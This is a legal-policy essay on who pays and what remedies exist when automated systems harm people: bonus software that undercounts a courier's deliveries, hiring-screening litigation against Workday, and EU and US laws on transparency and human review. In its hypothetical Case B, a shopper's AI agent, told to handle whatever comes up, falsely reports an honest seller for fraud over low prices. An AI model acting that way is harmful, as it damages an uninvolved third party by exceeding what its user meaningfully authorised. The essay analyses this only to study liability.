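An ordinary negligence claim against the shopper would usually fail because, under the rule on pure economic loss, he owed the seller no duty of care. Breach is also uncertain, because letting the agent deal with whatever came up was careless, but perhaps no more careless than what most users do.

A court could treat the agent like an employee instead of asking whether the shopper himself was careless. An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose the shopper had chosen a well-reviewed agent and given it sensible instructions. He would have taken reasonable care, so he would owe nothing if the court saw the agent as a tool, like a lawnmower. But he could be liable if the court treated it like an employee, because a human assistant who reported a seller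 just for charging low prices would have been careless.

An advantage of the employee analogy is that a business can't reduce its liability by replacing a careless clerk with software that makes the same mistakes. But an employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and a machine has no legal duties to breach, so a court would have to judge the software by what a careful person would have done. The analogy is also harder to justify for a shopper than for a business, which profits from the work, can spread the cost over many customers and is more likely to have insurance.

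The analogy alone would not get the seller her money. A human assistant who filed the same report would often owe her nothing either, because her loss would still be purely economic.

The courier in Case A is unlikely to sue the supervisor, because the courier has a simpler claim against a richer party and an employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work.

### What the maker owes under EU product law

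The AI company has more money than the shopper, and in the EU it will soon face stricter rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the rules from 1985 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024).

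But the directive covers only three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health; damage to property, except property used only for work; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its introduction lists pure economic loss and discrimination among the kinds of damage that should not trigger liability by themselves.

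The directive therefore covers lost earnings only if they result from one of the listed harms. Suppose defective software disables the brakes on the courier's electric bike. He breaks his wrist, misses a week of work and falls short of 900 deliveries. The bike's manufacturer has to compensate him for the 600-euro bonus, because he lost it through an injury. If he loses the same bonus because defective payroll software lost twenty scans, the software's manufacturer owes him nothing under the directive.

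He also cannot argue that the missing scans are corrupted data, because they are work data. A delivery diary on his own phone would not qualify either, because the directive excludes data used even partly for work. The seller's claim against the AI company fails for the same reasons, since she lost sales and her listings are business data.

The exclusion matters because the directive is strong in other respects. It covers the learning machines that worried Matthias. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise through machine learning after the sale, as long as it still controls the software. It can't exclude this liability by contract, and it doesn't pay less if a third party also contributed to the damage. It does have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can limit this defence. EU legislators have largely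 closed the liability gap for injuries caused by learning machines, but the gap remains for people underpaid because of them.

The directive doesn't affect claims under contract law, national tort law or data-protection law. Data-protection law may be useful to workers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation for financial losses caused by a breach of its rules, even without an injury or damaged property. They still have to prove the breach and the loss, and an ordinary miscalculation is not always a breach. The regulation doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so it probably wouldn't help the seller against the shopper.

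### The directive that never became law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In May 2025 the parliamentary committee for the internal market called the proposal premature and unnecessary. By then the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so that October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the official reason was that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree. The Commission said it would consider a revised proposal or a different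 approach.

National tort law therefore still governs fault-based claims about AI, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. The proposal would have made it easier to prove who caused a loss, but left national law to decide which losses can be compensated. Easier proof might have helped a French claimant who couldn't inspect an AI system considerably, but it would have been of little use to a seller in Germany or another country that restricts claims for pure economic loss.

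### When the vendor acts for the employer

The most important test of a vendor's liability so far concerns job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used screening software from Workday, that he was turned down every time, and that the software discriminates by age, race and disability. A rejected applicant loses possible future earnings but has no contract with the employer or its software vendor. American discrimination law still gives applicants a claim, and it applies to employers' agents (people or companies that act on an employer's behalf) as well as to employers.

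In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley to sue Workday as an agent of its customers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains the distinction the court drew. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's seller is not the employer's agent, because it plays no part in the decision. But Workday's tools allegedly did part of a recruiter's job by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

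If courts applied the same distinction to Case A, they might treat the two versions of the bonus software differently. In the first version, the director chose the threshold of 900 and the software only applies it, much like a spreadsheet. In the learning version, the program developed its own rule for deleting scans, which looks more like taking over the clerks' job.

The court has since widened the case. In May 2025 it provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide action on the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 it held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under the California law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct.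 The applicants therefore don't first have to show that Workday's customers are liable.

The applicants have had less success getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which sits in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. According to Strydom, the court also ruled that the company's bias tests of one tool are confidential, because Workday's lawyers had used them to give legal advice. So even if the applicants can sue Workday, they may not be able to see how its software treated them.

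The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate, whether Workday acted as an agent or whether it owes anyone money. Workday denies the claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, quotes a company statement that its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age action and to reject wider class actions, which it says could include millions of people. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

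According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications fail at any employer. If the software raised the rejection rate from 90% to 95%, it would halve people's chances, and nearly all of them would still describe rejection or silence. Workday's point that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants is more serious, since someone the software never assessed can't have lost a job because of it.

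The case does not overturn the ruling on ADP, even in California. If payroll software loses scans at random, a worker there has to claim the missing wages from the employer. If it deletes more of women's scans than men's, the women may also be able to sue the vendor, even if the amount missing from their payslips is the same as in the first situation.

### Dividing 600 euros

When several parties are at fault, the claimant's compensation also depends on how the law divides the damages. Suppose a firm uses a vendor's software to write references. The software confuses two people and wrongly reports that the firm dismissed a former driver for theft. Her new employer makes her wait a week while it investigates, so she loses 600 euros in wages. A court puts 50% of the fault on the firm for sending the reference unchecked, 40% on the vendor for the mix-up, and 10% on the driver for ignoring an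 email that asked her to check her record. The vendor is insolvent and can pay nothing.

| Rule | What the firm pays | Who bears the vendor's 240 euros | What the driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant pays only its own share | 300 euros | The driver | 300 euros |
| Joint and several liability: either defendant can have to pay for both | 540 euros | The firm | 540 euros |
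| Contributory negligence: any fault by the claimant bars the claim | 0 euros | The driver | 0 euros |

The first two rows assume comparative negligence, so the court deducts the driver's own 10% share of the fault, or 60 euros. Under joint and several liability, the firm has the right to recover 240 euros from the vendor, but that right is worthless if the vendor has no money. Someone has to bear that loss, and the firm, unlike the driver, chose the vendor and could have asked whether it was insured.

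Many American states use thresholds instead. Nguyen and colleagues describe a rule under which claimants lose everything only if they bear at least half the fault, which would not affect the driver. Under another rule, a defendant has to pay the other defendants' shares only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. The firm, at 50%, would then pay only its own share of 300 euros. If the court put 51% on the firm and 39% on the vendor, the firm would pay 540 euros to cover both shares. Where any contributory negligence bars recovery, a blameless claimant can lose her entire award if the court assigns her even 1% of the fault, so it matters that some mock jurors shifted blame from the machine to the person it had harmed.

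None of this affects the courier's wage claim, because he is claiming a debt, not damages for negligence. The firm owes him 600 euros even if he carelessly failed to check his scans.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. When someone sues over discrimination in a decision that software materially influenced, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the software's developer and how much with its deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law does not create joint and several liability, so unless existing Colorado law provides for it, the claimant bears the risk that the developer or deployer can't pay.

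The law also voids certain contract terms. For example, a vendor's contract might require the employer to reimburse the vendor for any damages. If a court finds the vendor 40% at fault for discrimination, the vendor generally can't use that term to make the employer pay the vendor's share. This protects small employers, who seldom have the power to negotiate a large vendor's terms.

But the rule on dividing fault covers only discrimination. It would not cover the courier's twenty lost scans in the original Case A. It might in the learning version, because the program mostly deletes scans from couriers who serve blocks of flats. If the firm gives those routes mainly to couriers from one ethnic group, the deletions could support a discrimination claim. The courier would also have to be an employee, because the law covers only work that creates an employment relationship. The law also makes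 an exception for "calculators" but doesn't define the term, so the exception might cover a program with a fixed formula.

The law would not help the seller. It does not cover selling lamps online, and it excludes content moderation and activities relating to fraud-prevention technology.

Colorado's law gives individuals no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces the duties to inform people and to review decisions, while discrimination claims rely on older laws. Under a broader provision, using automated decision-making technology in a covered decision is no defence to any obligation under state or federal law. An employer that owes wages therefore can't blame its software for not paying them, though most courts would probably have rejected that excuse anyway.

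### Losses that leave no practical claim

A valid claim isn't worth pursuing if it costs more than it can be expected to bring in. Suppose a claim takes 200 euros in fees and time that the claimant can't get back, and has an 80% chance of success. The courier can expect 480 euros from his claim for 600, so he gains 280 on average by suing. A worker whose timekeeping software deducts 2.50 euros from her pay for each shift has lost 50 euros after 20 shifts. She can expect 40 euros from suing, so she loses 160 on average. Her claim becomes worth pursuing only after 100 shifts, if she has noticed the error by then and the time limit for her first shifts hasn't passed. These figures also leave out the risk of falling out with an employer who decides her shifts, which may matter more to her than the fees and time.

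The seller's position is worse. If her lost profit is 200 euros and her chance of winning is 15%, her claim is worth 30 euros on average. She may have a better claim under her contract with the marketplace, but marketplaces usually reserve the right to hide listings while they investigate. If the marketplace followed its own terms, she probably has no claim against it.

Joining similar claims can make small losses worth pursuing, but only if they have enough in common. Claims over payroll errors often do. If one import fault removed scans from 2,000 couriers, a single expert could explain it for all of them, and the firm's records would show how much each had lost. Hiring claims are harder to join. Workday argues that separate recruiters at hundreds of employers made the decisions, and that a court would therefore have to examine them job by job. If the court agrees, thousands of applicants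 could be left with claims that few can afford to bring alone.

Many people never consider whether a claim is worth the cost because they don't know they have one. Claims Journal reports that there have been few lawsuits over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing that employers use it. Similarly, a courier with a valid claim for 600 euros won't make it if he thinks he just had a slow month.

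## What can the affected person find out, contest and have corrected?

A courier who thinks he had a slow month has no reason to complain. To recover his 600 euros, he has to learn that software decided his bonus, find out how it reached 892, get someone with authority to review the decision, and collect the money. Lawmakers in Europe and California have created rights that cover some of these steps, mostly on the assumption that people want a human to make such decisions or at least check them. Experiments in which people's own earnings were at stake only partly support that assumption.

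### Whom do people want to decide?

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let 192 people, nearly all of them students, choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. Participants first earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a reasoning puzzle). The researchers then paired them, and the decision-maker decided for each type of token whether to leave the tokens where they were or move some to the other person. If the two participants wanted different decision-makers, a random draw determined which one they got.

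The human was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee and an instruction to be fair. The algorithm imitated 506 people who had answered a survey about fair divisions. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have left the tokens alone, so the algorithm left them alone with 76% probability.

Participants chose the algorithm in 64% of 1,152 choices. Each person made six of these choices, so the choices are not independent, but counting each person only once would still give a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 70%. Gogoll and Uhl had found that people preferred humans, but their participants were delegating a decision about someone else's money.

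Fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference for the algorithm. In some sessions the human could see which of two paintings each participant liked, which gave him a possible reason to favour one participant. Participants chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time in those sessions and 63.3% of the time in the others. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human.

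After seeing the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of satisfaction and fairness, with their gains or losses taken into account. This small advantage shrank to 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness when Chugunova and Luhan included participants who had no choice of decision-maker, and either of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

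Consistency mattered much more. Participants rated a decision 1.4 points less fair if it followed no recognisable principle, such as one that shared out tokens earned by effort but not those won by luck. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time and the humans 3%. Participants readily accepted principles they did not share, as long as the decision-maker applied them consistently.

Nobody in this experiment could ask for reasons or appeal, so the experiment doesn't show that people would give up those rights to have an algorithm decide. A courier, for example, might sensibly want software to count his deliveries and a person to hear his complaint about the count.

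Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, studied a bonus much like the one in Case A. Each of 254 workers had 120 points, worth $1.20, and chose how many to give up as "effort". A manager earned two points for each point a worker gave up. A worker whose effort reached the manager's threshold got a bonus of 120 points. The manager set the threshold before seeing the worker's effort in the automated version, and after seeing it in the other version. The "automation" was only a rule fixed in advance, as in the original Case A.

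Workers gave up 10.7 fewer points on average when the threshold was fixed in advance. They were not significantly less likely to call the process fair (81%, compared with 84% for the other version), though a sample of this size could easily miss a gap of ten percentage points. But they expected managers to set the automated threshold about 11 points lower, and managers did not. This mistake can leave a worker much worse off. With a threshold of 68, a worker who gives up 70 points ends with 170, while one who gives up 60 ends with 60. Telling workers the threshold would prevent this mistake, but the courier already knows his threshold is 900 and needs to know what the software counted.

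### Which laws apply?

Three EU laws and one from California matter most for someone in the courier's position. Their coverage differs considerably:

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover pay? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data an organisation processes | Yes, though its special rules on automated decisions require a significant effect | Since 2018 |
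| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labour platforms, including the self-employed | Yes | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | People affected by AI in certain fields, including the management of workers | Probably, if the software counts as AI | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Employees | Not directly | From 1 July 2027 |

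The Platform Work Directive grants the most detailed rights, but only four EU countries wrote it into national law on time, as Stawiska reported. In the other 23, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this helps only where existing law leaves room for that interpretation.

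The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, and employers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU legislators postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties will not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, because the Act does not count it as AI. The Act would therefore not cover the original version of the bonus software, though it would probably cover the version that learns.

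The directive doesn't protect the courier either if he is employed by an ordinary delivery firm. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that a planned EU law, the Quality Jobs Act, should fill this gap with rights covering every sector and every kind of software, including independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They cite an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger ones already used AI or algorithmic management. The European Commission had not published its proposal by 30 November 2026, but the responsible vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to publish it in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it.

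### Learning that a machine decided

Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes significant decisions by purely automated means has to tell people so when it collects their data, and again if they ask. In practice, the courier will find this in a privacy notice he received when he was hired. The Platform Work Directive also requires a platform to explain in writing, by a worker's first day, which automated systems it uses to monitor people or make decisions about them, what data those systems use and which factors matter most.

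According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), California's law requires an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone to send a separate, plainly written notice with the decision. The notice must say that the employer relied on the system and that a human corroborated the result, name a person to contact, and state that retaliation is illegal. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would also have required advance notice.

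None of these notices would reliably alert the courier. He would learn from a general notice that software calculates bonuses, which he may already know, and an employer can give notice after the event only if it realises that it has decided something. In Case A the firm does not think it has refused the courier anything, because as far as it can see he made 892 deliveries and did not qualify. The Platform Work Directive requires written reasons when a platform refuses to pay for work, but a platform could argue that not paying an unearned bonus is not a refusal. A payslip line such as "892 deliveries counted, bonus paid from 900, full list attached" would be more useful, because the courier could see the count and check it against the list.

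### Getting the reasons

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data. If the organisation made a significant decision about them by purely automated means, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The request is normally free. The organisation has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex, so someone who was denied a bonus may have rent due before they get an explanation.

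In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that "meaningful information" about an automated decision means an intelligible explanation of how the person's data was actually used to reach the result. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

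An explanation of this kind works well for a credit score, where the applicant knows her own income and wants to know how much it counted. In Case A, the firm could truthfully tell the courier that eight more deliveries would have earned him his bonus, but that would be useless to him. He needs the copy of his data. In the learning version, a complete copy would include the twenty scans that the program deleted as duplicates. In the original version, those scans never reached the bonus software, so a copy of its records would show only 892. The missing twenty may still be on the scanner or in the dispatch system. The courier is entitled to those records too, but he will get them only if he knows to ask for them or the firm searches thoroughly.

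Drivers have used Article 15 to find out about pay. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against Uber and its competitor Ola. It held that Uber had to explain the automated systems that matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and that Ola had to explain how it used drivers' "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court gave more weight to the drivers' interest in understanding decisions about their work.

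The Commission proposed in November 2025 to let organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. How courts would interpret "abuse" is unclear. A company could argue that the drivers who requested their trip records mainly to support a pay claim had a purpose unrelated to data protection. A worker could reply that checking the accuracy of his work records is one of the main reasons the right exists.

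The Platform Work Directive avoids some of these difficulties. It entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a platform can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that a human signed off on it. The platform must also provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. California's law gives less. A dismissed employee can request a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. An earlier version of the bill would have entitled her to a copy of the last 12 months of that data. A copy could show her that the system logged her as idle one afternoon while she was in a meeting, which a description such as "productivity and attendance records" would not.

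### A human who can change the result

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Commission's 2025 proposal would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier to automate a bonus list, but the courier would keep his right to have a person look at the result.

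The courier's rights under Article 22 then depend on whether the decision counts as purely automated. If a signature were enough to make it human, the supervisor's approval of 140 names would deprive him of those rights, although it did nothing to protect him. Courts have resisted this reading in two ways.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to her. The agency, SCHUFA, argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the number was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number and SCHUFA had not refused the loan. In Case A, the total of 892 determines whether the courier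 gets a bonus, so he could argue that calculating the total was the decision. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA predicted behaviour and the bonus software only counts deliveries.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for suspected fraud and said that staff on a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases first. The Amsterdam court concluded that this human involvement was hardly more than symbolic, because Uber had sent the drivers standard messages, had not heard their side before deciding, and had not shown that its reviewers had the knowledge to judge the evidence. European data-protection authorities had taken a similar view in guidelines of 2018, which say that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

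The supervisor in Case A would fail this test, since she had 26 seconds per name and no scans. A payroll clerk would pass it if she recounted the scans, asked the courier about his route and could add the bonus herself. She would pass even if she ended up agreeing with the software, because the test concerns how she reached her conclusion, and a reviewer who agrees with a correct decision has done her job.

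Workers who win such a case do not always get an explanation. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber still had not properly explained why it deactivated two drivers, and that it owed them 584,000 euros in penalties for ignoring the order. Few workers could go to court repeatedly, as these drivers did with the support of a union and a campaign group.

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions, those to suspend or close a worker's account, even if the worker hasn't complained. For other automated decisions, including those about pay, a worker can request a review, and the platform has to give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. The directive also protects overseers from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the system, which matters if the override costs their employer money.

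### What do "solely" and "primarily" mean in California?

SB 947 forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee, and requires a human to corroborate the result if they rely on it "primarily". The law defines neither word. Suppose a warehouse dismisses employees whom its software scores below 50 out of 100, and an employee scores 41. If nobody looks at her case, the employer has relied solely on the software and has broken the law, even if the score is accurate. If a manager compares the score with her personnel file and dismisses her mainly because of the score, the employer has relied primarily on the software and has to send her the notice. If the manager has already decided to dismiss her for a theft caught on camera and only glances at the score, the employer probably hasn't relied on the software solely or primarily.

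A manager might also click "approve" without reading anything. A court could well treat this as sole reliance, as the Amsterdam judges did under European law. Even if the court found only primary reliance, the employer would have broken the law, because nobody had corroborated the score. Employers will be tempted to describe the score as a minor factor to avoid both the human check and the notice. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

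These rules don't cover decisions about pay. Withholding a bonus because of a low score is probably not discipline, although cutting someone's pay as a punishment might be. A more general provision forbids employers from using automated systems to violate any labour law, which would include laws on unpaid wages. That provision might still not cover the courier's bonus software, because the law applies only to systems that assist or replace human discretion and expressly excludes calculators and databases.

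Most app-based drivers and couriers in California fall outside the law because they are not employees. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed the June 2026 version of the bill, which also covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing someone from an app. The legislature later removed the word from the main provisions, but it remains in the clause on the burden of proof.

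### Checking the machine against its own data

In California, the human who checks the system's result may corroborate it with the same data that the system used. Other evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, is optional. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office first promised "independent verification", in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, but promised only "verification" when the Senate approved the final version.

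SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post, objects that having a supervisor check automated decisions adds little. It cites a letter in which an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could always override the system. A supervisor who looks only at the system's figures will usually approve its decisions, and her signature then makes them look more considered than they were.

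The strength of this objection depends on where the error lies. Suppose a scanner logs an employee as idle for 40 minutes while she is helping an injured colleague. A manager who checks the warning against the scanner log will find 40 idle minutes and confirm it, because the log itself is wrong about what she was doing. If the log is right but the software adds it up wrongly, or deletes entries it mistakes for duplicates, a manager who goes back to the log can find the error, much as most of Beck and colleagues' participants caught copying errors when they had the source in front of them. In the learning version of Case A, the system's own raw data would be enough to save the courier's bonus.

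The check is worth very little unless the reviewer opens the records behind the score. California's law requires her to corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other supporting evidence, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly she has to examine them. It also forbids the employer to use a result that she finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but she has to discover the problem first. The employee is the person most likely to know about the injured colleague, yet the law doesn't require anyone to ask her before the decision. The GDPR is better on this point because it entitles the employee to give her side, though she may have to wait until after she has lost her job.

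### Getting the money

Of the laws in the table, the Platform Work Directive comes closest to ordering repayment. If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer adequate compensation if it can't. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. This duty to prevent repeats would have mattered for Robodebt, where tribunals could correct decisions only one case at a time.

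The GDPR is a less direct way for the courier to get his money. He can have inaccurate personal data corrected, so the firm has to change his count from 892 to 912. He can then use the corrected count to support a contract claim for the bonus. If the firm refuses to correct the count, he can complain to a data-protection authority for free, but the authority's main penalty is a fine, which he doesn't receive.

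California's employees depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce SB 947, while an earlier version would also have let them sue for damages. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employee who earns $3,000 a month and spends two months looking for a new job after an unlawful dismissal loses $6,000, so the penalty does little to deter employers and doesn't replace her wages. Courts can also order an employer to stop the violation, and the law mentions punitive damages, which could matter more than the penalty in a serious case.

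People also drop out at every step. Suppose a fault underpays 100 couriers. If half of them notice, half of those ask for their data, half of those reach a person with the authority to help, and half of those succeed, about six get their money. A firm that learns of the fault from the first complaint could recalculate all 100 bonuses. The Platform Work Directive's duty to prevent similar decisions applies to future decisions, so even under the Directive it is unclear whether the other 94 would be paid without asking.

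A complaint also can't correct a rule that works as intended. If 900 deliveries a month is an unreasonable target, a courier who made 880 has no error to report. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data-protection law and still impose such targets, and they want unions to be able to bargain over a system's introduction and design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms is a small sample, but bargaining addresses the target itself, unlike any of the individual rights.

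### When the affected person is a stranger

The seller in Case B knows something has happened because her listings have disappeared. Her strongest rights are against the marketplace. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that hides someone's content must tell them why, including whether it acted on a report and whether it used automated means. Unless the platform is a small business, it must also offer a free complaints procedure, and it may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The evidence against the seller is a low price for a lamp, so she will probably get her listings back if a person at the marketplace looks at it.

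The seller will have more trouble finding out which shopper reported her. The marketplace has to name the reporter only where that is strictly necessary. If she trades under her own name, she can use the GDPR to ask where the data about her came from, but the marketplace will weigh her request against the reporter's privacy. These limits protect people who report real fraud, but they also apply when an AI agent sends a mistaken report. The shopper may not know that his agent has sent one.

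Publicly documented agents offer strangers very little. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar public sources on AI agents. They recorded which functions each source described clearly:

| What the source clearly described | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent could use | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
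| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one source described a clear way to challenge an action. It was about designing AI that people can contest and did not describe a working agent. Another 28 mentioned something relevant but gave too little detail about how it worked.

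These figures probably make deployed products look worse than they are. Forty-six of the sources were research papers, and a paper that tests whether an agent can book a flight would not normally describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources by hand, only one person coded them, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. But an unpublished procedure is little help to the seller, because she is not the AI company's customer and has nobody to ask about it.

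Shi and DiFranzo suggest tracing one action from the permission behind it to the means of challenging it. In Case B, the permission was the instruction to deal with whatever came up, and the action was the report. The AI company may have a complete record of both, but that record would help the seller only if the report included a reference number, a label saying that an AI agent had filed it, and a contact address for someone who could withdraw it. She wouldn't need the shopper's name or the rest of his shopping history, so his privacy would be safe.

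A label would also help the marketplace, which could ask for better evidence before hiding listings because of an agent's report. At present, if the seller's complaint succeeds, the marketplace may tell only her. The shopper then doesn't learn that the report was false, and his agent may report the next cheap lamp it finds.

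## Which rule for assigning responsibility works best?

Under present law, the courier can usually recover his 600 euros from the delivery firm, but the seller will probably recover nothing from the shopper or the AI company. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules that would change who pays or who has to explain. These rules can be compared by whether the affected person gets paid, whether the party able to prevent errors has a reason to do so, whether anyone takes the blame for what they could not control, and how much the rule costs to run.

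### When is a check worth paying for?

Suppose a check costs 5 euros per decision and cuts the chance of an error from 2% to 0.5%. Each error costs an outsider 600 euros. The check reduces the expected loss per decision from 12 euros to 3, a saving of 9 euros for a cost of 5, so somebody should carry it out. But a party that bears only a share *s* of the losses saves 9*s* euros, so it will pay for the check only if *s* is more than 5/9, or about 0.56.

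| Who bears the losses | What the check saves each party | Does anyone pay 5 euros for it? |
|---|---|---|
| One party, and every victim claims | 9 euros | Yes |
| Two parties with equal shares, each deciding alone | 4.50 euros | No |
| One party, but only a third of victims claim | 3 euros | No |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little. The second row of the table shows the opposite danger, where all the parties share the loss and none bears enough of it.

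Two firms can solve that problem with a contract. If a payroll vendor and its customer each pay 2.50 euros towards the check, each saves 4.50 euros. They could also agree that one of them will carry out the check and bear all the losses, with the price adjusted to compensate it. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies are well placed to settle such matters themselves, before or after something goes wrong.

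A contract can't solve the problem in the third row. The firms save only 3 euros between them, however they divide it, because the other 6 euros belong to people who never claim and have no part in the negotiations. When only a third of victims claim, a firm will pay for the check only if it owes more than 1,000 euros per claim or must compensate everyone affected once it learns of a fault.

Unpaid wages are an even harder case. The delivery firm owed the courier 600 euros from the start, so if he claims his bonus, the firm is no worse off than if its software had been right. If only a third of underpaid couriers claim, the firm gains 400 euros on average from each error. The check would be worthwhile for the firm only if it had to pay a surcharge on each late bonus. The surcharge would have to be more than about 333 euros if everyone claimed, and more than about 2,200 euros if a third did.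 These figures leave out the firm's reputation and the time its staff spend on complaints. An order to pay what the firm owes therefore compensates a courier who complains, but gives it little reason to look for errors.

### Making one business pay

The simplest proposal is to make one party pay whether or not it was at fault. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends this for high-risk AI systems. The "operator", who controls the system and benefits economically from using it, would pay first and could then recover money from other companies that contributed to the harm. An injured person therefore wouldn't have to work out which of several companies caused the failure, a task that can cost more than the claim is worth.

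One objection is that the operator, who is often the delegator, may have to pay even after choosing good software and supervising it well. Bertolini accepts this, on the ground that whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear its costs. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that trade on their own account, raises a second objection: if the people behind an agent bear full liability, they will control it tightly and limit what it can do. That is a drawback when an agent is looking for bargains, but most people would want tight control over software that can withhold someone's wages.

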